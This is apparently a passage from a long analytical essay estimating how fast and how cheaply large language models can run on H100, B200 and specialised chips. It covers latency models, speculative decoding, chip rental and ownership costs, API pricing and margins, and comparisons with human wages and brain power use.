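The B200 has 2.2 to 2.4 times the memory, bandwidth and arithmetic throughput of the H100, so on paper it matches a little over two H100s, whichever of the three is the limit. The smallest installation for Model A still has enough arithmetic throughput for about 370 copies, and long contexts are still a problem.

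In practice, the improvement can be larger. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1* lists a throughput of 2,701 tokens per second for a B200 and 422 for an H200 when DeepSeek-R1 runs at 59 tokens per second for each user, a ratio of 6.4. At 98 tokens per second for each user, the ratio is 3.4. The B200 has only about 2.3 times the H200's arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth, so differences in software or in how the model is split across chips presumably explain part of the gain.

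The B200 can also multiply 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, which the H100 can't do. Storing Model A's weights in 4 bits halves the number of H100s needed to hold them, to 625, but each copy's arithmetic still takes 3.4 H100s. On B200s, it halves both figures, to 278 chips for the weights and about 0.7 of a chip for each copy's arithmetic. Model B would fit on three B200s.

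## How fast a single copy can run, and what the speed costs

Model A could generate only about 14 tokens per second on the 1,250 H100s that hold its weights. Ten times as many chips wouldn't make it ten times as fast, because most of the steps in generating text have to happen in a fixed order.

### Depth and width

A language model generates tokens one after another, and computing each token also takes a series of sequential steps. Each transformer layer depends on the output of the previous layer, and within a layer, usually two to four matrix products have to run in sequence.

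Several chips can share one matrix product, though. An A100 takes about 25 microseconds (millionths of a second) to multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a batch of 256 vectors. Four A100s that each take a quarter of the matrix need about 6 microseconds. Engineers can mostly make up for a wider model's bigger matrices by adding chips. A deeper model has more layers, which must run in order, so layer 50 can't start until layer 49 has finished, however many chips there are.

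### Steinhardt's 0.7 milliseconds

In 2022, Steinhardt worked out how fast a forward pass could be on a well-designed cluster. He treated the model as a series of matrix products and asked how finely engineers could divide each one among chips. When a chip gets a smaller block of the matrix and a smaller batch, its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to fetch and exchange. Once the block and batch are small enough, the chip spends more time waiting for data than multiplying.

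On A100s, the smallest block that still keeps the chip busy takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Real chips reach only 30 to 50 percent of their peak, and each operation has a fixed delay of about 1.5 microseconds, so he allowed 4 to 5 microseconds. A model like DeepMind's Chinchilla has about 160 products in a row:

- time per token = 160 × 4.5 microseconds ≈ 0.7 milliseconds

That is about 1,400 tokens per second, or 140 times the reference rate. By Steinhardt's figures, a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read one word. The calculation leaves out the model's width, because a wider model just needs more chips. For widths common at the time, he estimated that the model would need roughly 500 to 2,000 A100s.

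He also found that doubling the cost per token could make the model four times as fast. If engineers make the batch and the sides of each block k times smaller, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do. Its utilisation falls k-fold, so it finishes k² times sooner, and the cost per token rises only k-fold.

Steinhardt pointed out that this rule stops working once the fixed delays dominate. In his example, about 1.5 of the 4.5 microseconds is already delay, so the rule could speed up that cluster threefold at most.

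### Why a real model was 40 times slower

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) measured the speed of PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters. On 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, with 8-bit weights and a batch of 64, PaLM took 28.5 milliseconds per token, or 35 tokens per second. Utilisation was 14 percent, well below the 40 percent or so that Steinhardt assumed, so by his rule PaLM should have taken less than 0.7 milliseconds per token.

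Part of the gap comes from the hardware and the depth of the model. For Google's chips, Steinhardt's formula gives about 9 microseconds per matrix product. The figure is this high mainly because data moves more slowly between these chips than in the cluster he imagined. PaLM has 118 layers and needs about 236 products in a row, which take about 2 milliseconds at full utilisation and about 5 milliseconds at 40 percent.

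The small number of chips explains some of the rest. Each of the 64 chips held about 8.5 gigabytes of weights and took 7 milliseconds to read them. That leaves about 21 milliseconds, or 180 microseconds per layer, for exchanging results and other overheads. By the paper's formula, sending the data for the feedforward blocks should take about 1 millisecond in total, so delay probably accounted for much of the remaining time.

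*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reaches a similar result for the A100. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix product, but around 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of its arithmetic units. At 100 microseconds each, 236 products would take 24 milliseconds, close to what Google measured on its own chips.

When Pope and colleagues aimed for low chip time per token instead, with a batch of 512, PaLM took 94 milliseconds per token, or 10.7 tokens per second, which is almost exactly the reference rate. The faster setting was 3.3 times as fast and used about 2.4 times as much chip time per token. Steinhardt's rule predicts a speedup of nearly 6 for that increase in chip time, and the faster setting also had the advantage of smaller weights.

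### More chips can make a model slower

Erdil's 2025 model explains why the cheap speedup ends. When several chips share a matrix product, each has only part of the answer, and they have to add up their parts before the next product can start. The more chips take part, the longer this takes. In the simplest version of his model:

- time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

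The 4 is the number of exchanges in each layer. Adding chips shortens the time for reading weights but lengthens the time for exchanging results. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its weights take 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each:

| H100s | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 ms | 13.3 ms | 68 |
| 42 | 4.2 ms | 2.5 ms | 148 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 ms | 0.1 ms | 42 |

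The model would run fastest on 42 chips, and it would be slower on 1,000 chips than on 8. Engineers can make the delay grow more slowly as chips are added by having the chips exchange results in a branching pattern, but they can't eliminate it.

According to the formula, the shortest possible time per token for large models is proportional to the number of layers and to the two-thirds power of the width. Quadrupling a model's parameters therefore makes each token take about 1.6 times as long if the designer doubles the width, but four times as long if the designer adds layers. Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20 percent.

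Developers usually make bigger models both deeper and wider. Erdil finds that a dense model's speed then falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count. The measurements for PaLM fit this well. The best times were about 4 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion.

Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters ran at about 400 tokens per second on Nvidia chips. Model A is 12,500 times as big, so under this rule it should run about 112 times slower, at 3.6 tokens per second, which is slower than a person reads aloud.

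The estimate of 14 tokens per second is higher because it assumes only 200 layers, fewer than a model of that size would have if developers kept making models deeper at the usual rate. Erdil's fuller equations, which include the branching pattern, give about 18 tokens per second on 5,000 H100s, which is close to the maximum. Four times the hardware therefore adds less than a third to the speed. With 100 wider layers instead, the same 5,000 chips would reach about 31 tokens per second. A dense brain-sized model could probably run at human speed on H100s, but only if its designers kept it shallow, and it couldn't go much faster.

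### Letting a small model draft

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per forward pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. Checking is quick, like reading a prompt, because all the tokens are available at once.

The procedure goes like this:

1. The small model writes, say, four tokens, and the computer records how probable the small model thought each one was.
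2. The large model computes its own probability for each of the four.
3. The computer keeps a token if the large model thinks it at least as probable as the small one did. Otherwise it keeps the token with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token that the small model gave 50 percent and the large one 25 percent survives half the time.
4. At the first rejection, the computer discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model had underrated.

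The last two steps correct the small model's biases exactly, so any given text is as likely as if the large model had written it alone, and the small model affects only the speed.

The gain depends on how often the drafted tokens are accepted. If each is accepted with probability a, a draft of n tokens yields an average of (1 − aⁿ) ÷ (1 − a) tokens per pass. With four tokens and a probability of 80 percent, that is about 3. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting and checking four tokens takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so text is generated about twice as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent between models in the Llama series. He calculates that drafting would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and increase the cost per token by only about 12 percent.

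The formula assumes that every token is equally easy to guess. A small model can presumably guess the end of a common phrase more easily than the decisive step of a proof, so hard reasoning may benefit less. Drafting also helps mixtures of experts less when they serve few users. One token needs 5 percent of Model B's weights, but four tokens that go to different experts need about 18 percent, so checking the draft requires reading more weights.

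### What speed costs on H100s

Erdil used the full equations to calculate speed and cost for several well-known models. The figures in the table are for H100s at $2 an hour, short texts, and drafts from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The compromise is the setting a provider would choose if its customers valued speed highly but not without limit.

| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | H100s | Compromise speed | H100s | Cost per million tokens |
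|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (as outsiders describe it) | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | $4.53 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the closest of these to Model B but somewhat smaller, so Model B should be able to reach under 200 tokens per second on H100s, or nearly 20 times the reference rate.

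The top speeds assume that one user has all the chips, whatever the cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, 48 chips cost $96 an hour and generate about 440,000 tokens an hour, or about $220 per million tokens. The last doubling of speed multiplies the price by nearly 170. A provider could get most of the extra speed for much less by letting some other users share the chips.

### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

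Forecasters who expect AI to automate research care about this trade-off because a fixed stock of chips can run many copies slowly or a few quickly. AI 2027 works through an example in which a dense model of 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of Model A's size, runs on 1,000 hypothetical chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second, and would do arithmetic as fast as 100 H100s.

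The company puts a complete model on every chip to run as many copies as possible. The weights take 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, and 11 of the remaining 12.8 terabytes can hold KV caches. AI 2027 estimates that this cache space is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. At each step, the chip reads all 16 terabytes of weights and caches and generates one token for every copy. A step takes 22 milliseconds, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. A thousand chips run 440,000 copies.

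To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each model over 10 chips and uses it to serve only 10 copies. Each step now requires reading 5.3 terabytes at 7,200 terabytes per second. Each copy can therefore generate 1,350 tokens per second, but the company can run only 1,000 copies.

AI 2027 expects a mixture of the two, averaging 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips in early 2027. By the same arithmetic, this is what the company would get by spreading each model over four chips:

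| Chips per model | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle setting looks like a good tradeoff, since the copies run five times as fast and total output falls by only an eighth. Going up to 1,350 tokens per second makes the copies another six times as fast, but cuts total output to a thirteenth.

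The calculation leaves out some important limits. The 11 terabytes give each copy 25 gigabytes of cache. With the 250 layers and 50,000-number vectors that AI 2027 assumes, the original transformer design would need 250 gigabytes per copy, even at 4 bits per number. The estimate therefore depends on a compact cache about a tenth of that size. This is reasonable to expect, since DeepSeek's compression saves more, but without a compact cache the same chips would hold only 44,000 copies.

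It also leaves out the limit on arithmetic. With 440 copies at 45 tokens per second, each chip would have to do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is the full 4-bit peak of a chip with 100 times an H100's arithmetic throughput, assuming it does 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones. At 30 percent utilisation, the copies would run at about 14 tokens per second. That is still slightly faster than the reference rate, so the forecast of a huge workforce at human speed holds, but the middle setting would lose most of its speed too.

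The fast setting has a different problem, which is the delay when chips exchange results. At 1,350 tokens per second, the model has to finish each of its 250 layers in 3 microseconds. On H100s, a single exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and Erdil counts four exchanges per layer. Those delays alone would limit the model to about 150 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. AI 2027 explicitly assumes no bottleneck between chips. That may hold for chips designed specifically for this job, but claims about very fast thinkers depend on this assumption more than on any other.

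### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies already sell chips built for speed, which keep the weights in small, very fast memory on the processor itself instead of in separate memory stacks beside it, as an H100 does. Groq's chip can read up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times as much as an H100. In the price and speed comparisons of 2024, Groq was only two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia hardware. Erdil's model predicts a speedup of about this size, because speed grows with roughly the cube root of bandwidth.

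Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. According to AI 2027, its WSE-3 can read 21,000 terabytes per second. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern Branwen cites a test in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 1,500 tokens per second, or 0.67 milliseconds per token. That is almost exactly what Steinhardt calculated for Chinchilla, a model of the same size and depth. His estimate of what is physically possible was roughly right, but reaching that speed took very different hardware.

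Seventy billion parameters is a small model by 2026 standards, though, and on-chip memory is tiny. A Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so Model B would need more than 4,000 of them at one byte per parameter. A WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes and costs $2 million to $3 million:

| | WSE-3 wafers to hold the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 23 | $46 million to $69 million |
| Model A | 2,273 | $4.5 billion to $6.8 billion |

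Two H100 servers can hold Model B and cost about $640,000 at AI 2027's prices. Nobody has shown that the square-root rule also holds on wafers. If it did, a dense model with a trillion parameters would run at about 400 tokens per second and Model A at about 40. However, splitting a model over thousands of wafers would bring back the communication delays that a single wafer avoids.

Gwern Branwen expects much higher speeds eventually. He suggests running the chips at higher clock speeds, building the weights permanently into the circuits, merging several layers into one wide layer, and training models to reason in far fewer tokens. With all of these, he wouldn't be surprised if a programming task that now takes 1.5 seconds took 10 milliseconds. This is speculation, and many of the ideas would change the model or the way it writes. They are good reasons to doubt that human speed is a natural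 limit, but we can't infer from them how fast a particular large model can run.

### What companies charge for a faster model

The best evidence about full-size models comes from companies that sell the same model at two speeds. In February 2026, Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude*, a post on his blog, that it was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* adds that the fast price rose to $225 for prompts over 200,000 tokens.

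Under Steinhardt's rule, running a model 2.5 times as fast would cost only 1.6 times as much. Anthropic's price suggests that real systems are well past the point where speed is that cheap, though the price also includes profit and reflects the scarcity of chips. Customers may be willing to pay it anyway. Erdil found that his model best fitted the 2024 market if the value of a token rises with about the cube of its speed, which would make a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast worth about 16 times as much.

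The price has fallen a lot since then. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the help page for its programming tool Claude Code, lists these prices for models that run up to 2.5 times faster than normal:

| Model in fast mode | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, February 2026) | $30 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | $10 | $50 |
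| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16 | $80 |

Fast output from Opus 5.5 costs only 1.6 times as much as standard output from Opus 4.6 did in February, and prompts of up to a million tokens no longer cost extra per token. Because these are different models, we can't tell from these prices how much cheaper speed has become.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers says that the model and its abilities stay the same, and that it mostly writes faster, with little change in the wait for the first token. This would fit with running smaller batches or spreading each model over more chips, since reading a prompt is already parallel, but Anthropic doesn't explain the method. The two modes keep separate caches, which suggests separate groups of servers. A user who switches to fast mode mid-conversation pays for the whole text again at the full fast-mode price.

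Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard mode for long tasks that an agent does alone. If a job can be split up, running several standard copies would be cheaper than running one fast copy at the launch price.

Anthropic gives its fast mode's speed only as a multiple of the standard speed. If the standard service ran at 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI thinks users expect, the fast mode would reach nearly 90. That is nine times the reference rate and close to what Erdil's equations allow for large models on H100s, but far below the 1,350 tokens per second in AI 2027's fastest setting.

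## What an hour of human-speed thinking costs

Renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, an hour of thinking at 10 tokens per second costs about $10 for Model A and half a cent for Model B. These figures count only each copy's share of the arithmetic. Customers pay more, and a job usually takes more than an hour's worth of tokens at that speed.

### What a chip rents for

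Rental prices vary a lot even for identical chips. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's cloud price as $5.97 an hour for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

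| Chip | Rent per hour | Date (2026) | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | mid-October | completed rentals |
| H100 | $3.53 | mid-October | median advertised |
| H100 | $5.97 | October | reserved from Amazon |
| H100 | $2.95 | 28 November | implied by the market |
| H200 | $6.88 | 28 November | implied by the market |
| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | implied by the market |
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November | implied by the market |
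| B300 | $7.19 | late November | Liquid Compute index |

The four implied prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind them. Its price for the B300, the successor to the B200, is 50 percent higher than the one in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, so its B200 price may also be too high. The H100 prices agree more closely, and $3 is a reasonable round number for them.

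Chips usually get cheaper to rent as they age. The H100's average rent fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Rising demand then pushed prices back up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for immediate hire sold out. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing 2026 increases of 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200.

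The H200 now rents for more than twice as much as the H100, although it mainly adds memory, so renters seem to be paying for memory because it is the scarce resource.

### What owning one costs

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 card without a server. AI 2027's prices work out at about $40,000 per chip with the server included. Accountants commonly spread this over six years, or 52,560 hours. Electricity and the building need assumptions, and the ones here are only illustrative: 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a building that costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. With 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and the cooling, an hour costs:

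- chip and server: $40,000 ÷ 52,560 = $0.76
- electricity: 1.3 × $0.10 = $0.13
- building: 1.3 × $12,000 ÷ 131,400 = $0.12

That comes to about $1 an hour, a third of the rent. If the chip lasts only four years, the total is about $1.40. Interest, repairs and staff add more, and an owner also pays for the hours when nobody uses the chip.

For newer chips the gap between owning and renting is just as wide. A server with eight B300s costs $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to listings cited by the South China Morning Post and relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, citing the Financial Times, gives a lower international price of about $600,000. At $7.19 per chip an hour, an American owner who rented out all eight around the clock would recover the server's price in 1.5 to 2.4 years. Owners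 can earn this much because chips are scarce. Rents could fall a long way if supply caught up, so $3 is not a technical constant.

The same server sells for around $3 million on China's grey market, which comes to about $7 per chip-hour over six years, excluding electricity.

### Model A and Model B at $3 an hour

| | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, share at 30% utilisation | 3.4 | $10 |
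| Model A, share at 10% utilisation | 10 | $30 |
| Model A, smallest installation | 1,250 | $3,750 |
| Model B, share at 30% utilisation | 0.0017 | $0.005 |
| Model B, share at 10% utilisation | 0.005 | $0.015 |
| Model B, share with 100,000 tokens of context, on 128 chips | 0.043 | $0.13 |
| Model B, smallest practical installation | 16 | $48 |

A lone user of Model A would pay $3,750 an hour, about as much as a small team of expensive lawyers. The same chips can do enough arithmetic to run about 370 copies, so a company with enough work for all of them would pay $10 an hour per copy. The difference is even bigger for Model B, where a private copy costs $48 an hour on chips that could run hundreds or thousands of copies.

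Model A costs more to run with 8-bit arithmetic on B200s than on H100s at the implied rent, because a B200 does 2.3 times as much of that arithmetic but costs 3.2 times as much. Its share is 1.5 B200s, or $14 an hour. With 4-bit arithmetic, the cost falls to about $7 an hour. If EconoTimes' B200 price is as far above the market as its B300 price may be, even the 8-bit version would cost slightly less on B200s than on H100s.

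The new chip looks better on measured throughput. In SemiAnalysis' DeepSeek-R1 tests, a B200 handled 3.4 to 6.4 times as many tokens as an H200. It rents for only 1.4 times as much, so each token would cost 2.5 to 4.6 times less. Dividing rent by peak FLOP/s does not capture this saving.

### Why customers pay more than the raw cost

An hour at the reference rate produces 36,000 tokens. Companies that sell access to models charge for each token, so their list prices give a cost per hour directly:

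| Model | List price per million output tokens | Cost of 36,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | $4.18 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | $10 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $0.72 |

Mistral Large 4 is almost exactly the size of Model B, but an hour of its output costs 30 times as much as Model B's, which costs half a cent. If Model B ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's own service, each copy would need 0.013 of a chip and cost about 4 cents an hour. Low utilisation, prompt reading and quiet hours therefore account for a factor of about 8 of the 30-fold difference.

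The remaining factor of 4 covers longer texts and profit. Memory alone costs about 13 cents an hour for a customer who keeps 100,000 tokens of context, which is nearly all of Mistral's price. Customers who ask short questions cost far less to serve and presumably provide most of the profit.

Anthropic's margin is easier to estimate because the company published its accounts to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. That left about 85 cents of every dollar after the cost of serving customers. If Opus 5.5 earns the average margin, serving an hour of its output costs Anthropic about 11 cents.

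Anthropic's serving costs fell from 88 percent of revenue in one year to 15 percent in the next, because revenue grew 14-fold while those costs little more than doubled. A list price is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware a model uses. The 15 percent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic runs all its work on shared chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between customers and research.

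The serving cost also excludes the cost of creating the model. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* calculates that the margin would fall to 55.5 percent if half of Anthropic's research spending counted as a cost of serving. Half is an arbitrary share, but some research clearly belongs in the serving cost, because models less than about six months old brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. With half included, the hour of Opus 5.5 costs about 32 cents.

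Reading usually adds the most to an agent's bill. Agents on RE-Bench read 58 tokens for each one they wrote. At that ratio, an agent that writes 36,000 tokens reads about 2.1 million. Opus 5.5's input probably costs $4 per million tokens at standard speed, half its fast-mode price, so reading would add more than $8 to the 72 cents. If the provider caches the earlier text and charges a tenth of the price for it, the hour costs about $1.60 in total.

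### Against a human wage

An hour of human work takes more tokens than an hour of thinking at human speed. At GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens, it costs:

| | Per million output tokens | Per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Model B, raw chip cost | $0.14 | $0.01 to $0.14 |
| Model B, with DeepSeek's efficiency | $1.10 | $0.11 to $1.10 |
| Mistral Large 4, list price | $4.18 | $0.42 to $4.18 |
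| GPT-5, list price | $10 | $1 to $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, list price | $20 | $2 to $20 |
| Model A, raw chip cost | $280 | $28 to $280 |

A model like Model B costs far less than the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer, even if many of its tokens are wasted.

Model A looked cheap at $10 an hour when running at thinking speed, but if it needs as many tokens as GPT-5, it costs between about half the lower wage and nearly three times the higher one, before any profit for the provider. With a million tokens per human hour and 30 percent utilisation, a dense model with about 27 trillion parameters would cost as much as a $75-an-hour engineer. At 10 percent utilisation, that threshold falls to 9 trillion. Both thresholds would be higher if a model that large needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.

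Employing a person costs more than their wages, because the employer also pays for office space, taxes and holidays. But using a model has an added cost too, because someone usually has to check its work. Ten minutes of checking by an engineer on $75 an hour costs $12.50, more than GPT-5's tokens for the whole task. So for models that are already cheap, further price cuts matter less to an employer than better reliability.

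### The $25 condition

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 16 percent chance that running human-level AI would cost less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent by 2043. This is one of ten steps that they say must all succeed for AI to be able to do nearly all human work by then, and the estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

They start from the brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and think it 80 percent likely that an AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years.

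At late-2026 rents and 30 percent utilisation, 10²⁰ FLOP/s costs about $500,000 an hour and 10²¹ FLOP/s costs about $5 million. Reaching $25 an hour would take a 20,000- to 200,000-fold improvement, which is close to the paper's own estimate of the gap. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cost is about $5 an hour, already below $25. The 16 percent therefore depends mostly on a brain estimate 100,000 to a million times higher than Carlsmith's.

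We can't yet tell whether the condition is met, because no AI can do nearly all human work. But GPT-5 does some professional tasks for $1 to $10 per hour of human work, and a model of Model B's size needs only about 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to keep pace with a person on such tasks. That is hundreds of times less than the bottom of their 80 percent range. If human-level AI resembles these models, it will easily meet the condition without better hardware.

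Their caution about hardware has held up better, because H100 rents have only about halved since late 2023 and have recently been rising. The first human-level system could also cost more than the target for a while. Greenblatt's hypothetical first expert-level AI costs $3,000 an hour, 120 times the $25 target. If the price fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed level of performance, it would reach $25 in slightly less than two years.

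### Power

At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, Model A's share of 3.4 chips uses about 4.4 kilowatts, as much as 220 human brains at 20 watts each. Model B's share uses about 2 watts, a tenth of what a brain uses. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's real service, Model B would use 17 watts, about the same as a brain.

At a million tokens per human hour, Model B would run 28 times as fast as human thinking speed and use about 470 watts with DeepSeek's efficiency. An employee's desktop computer and monitor can use a similar amount, so electricity is unlikely to make the model too expensive to use as a worker.

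Electricity is a small part of the bill for Model A too. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it comes to 44 cents of the $10. It would be hard to get enough electricity for a million copies, which would need 4.4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A million copies of Model B would need 2 to 17 megawatts.

The model's energy efficiency relative to the brain again depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 110 times as much computation per joule as an H100 at 30 percent utilisation. Model B can match the brain's power use only because it does a thousandth as much computation as the brain.

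### Are prices falling?

Token prices fell by nearly 60 percent between May and November 2026, according to Colette Kress, who was temporarily running Nvidia. But Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that she also said customers were renewing old contracts for H100-generation chips, which produce these tokens, at up to twice the original rate.

Chip rents can rise while token prices fall because the number of tokens a chip produces isn't fixed. If rents rise by a third and the provider keeps the same margin, each chip has to produce 3.3 times as many tokens for the token price to fall 60 percent. Software improvements of that size are common, and so are new models that use fewer parameters per token. The average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, which may do worse work.

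That is a good reason to prefer the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI puts the fall in that price at 13-fold a year since 2023, much faster than the roughly sixfold annual fall that Kress's figure implies. At Epoch AI's rate, an ability that costs $10 an hour now would cost about 77 cents a year later. But that rate measures how quickly old abilities get cheaper, and buyers mostly want new ones. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before, according to figures in OnlyCFO, and most of that went on its newest models.

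The price of a finished task is closest to what an employer cares about, and it can change by a different amount than the price per token. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, but the fast-mode price per token fell by only 20 percent. If the standard price fell by the same percentage, the new model must also have used about a quarter fewer tokens per task, so the drop in price per token understates the improvement. This comparison assumes the tasks stay the same. Ord found that longer tasks cost more per human hour, so a company that keeps giving its agents longer jobs could see that hourly cost rise while every published price falls.

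The 13-fold rate is therefore more useful for estimating how fast the cost of running a human-level model will fall after the first one appears than for estimating what the first one will cost to run.

### Which input matters most

With the most favourable inputs (100,000 tokens, 30 percent utilisation and $1 per chip-hour), Model B does an hour of human work for half a cent. With the least favourable (a million tokens, 5 percent utilisation and $6 per chip-hour), Model A does it for about $3,400, which is about 700,000 times as much.

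The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If they vary independently, the squares of their ranges add up, which gives a combined range of about 3.6 orders of magnitude. The number of active parameters alone has a range of 3.3 orders of magnitude, so knowing rents, utilisation and token counts exactly would narrow the estimate very little unless we also knew how big the model has to be.

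An estimate uses either the token rate or the tokens per human hour, so only one of those two rows applies at a time:

| Input | Low | High | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 100 trillion | 3.3 |
| Token rate for a stream of thought | 4 per second | 90 per second | 1.4 |
| Tokens per human hour of work | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.0 |
| Utilisation | 5% | 30% | 0.8 |
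| Price of an H100-hour | $1 (owned) | $6 (reserved from Amazon) | 0.8 |
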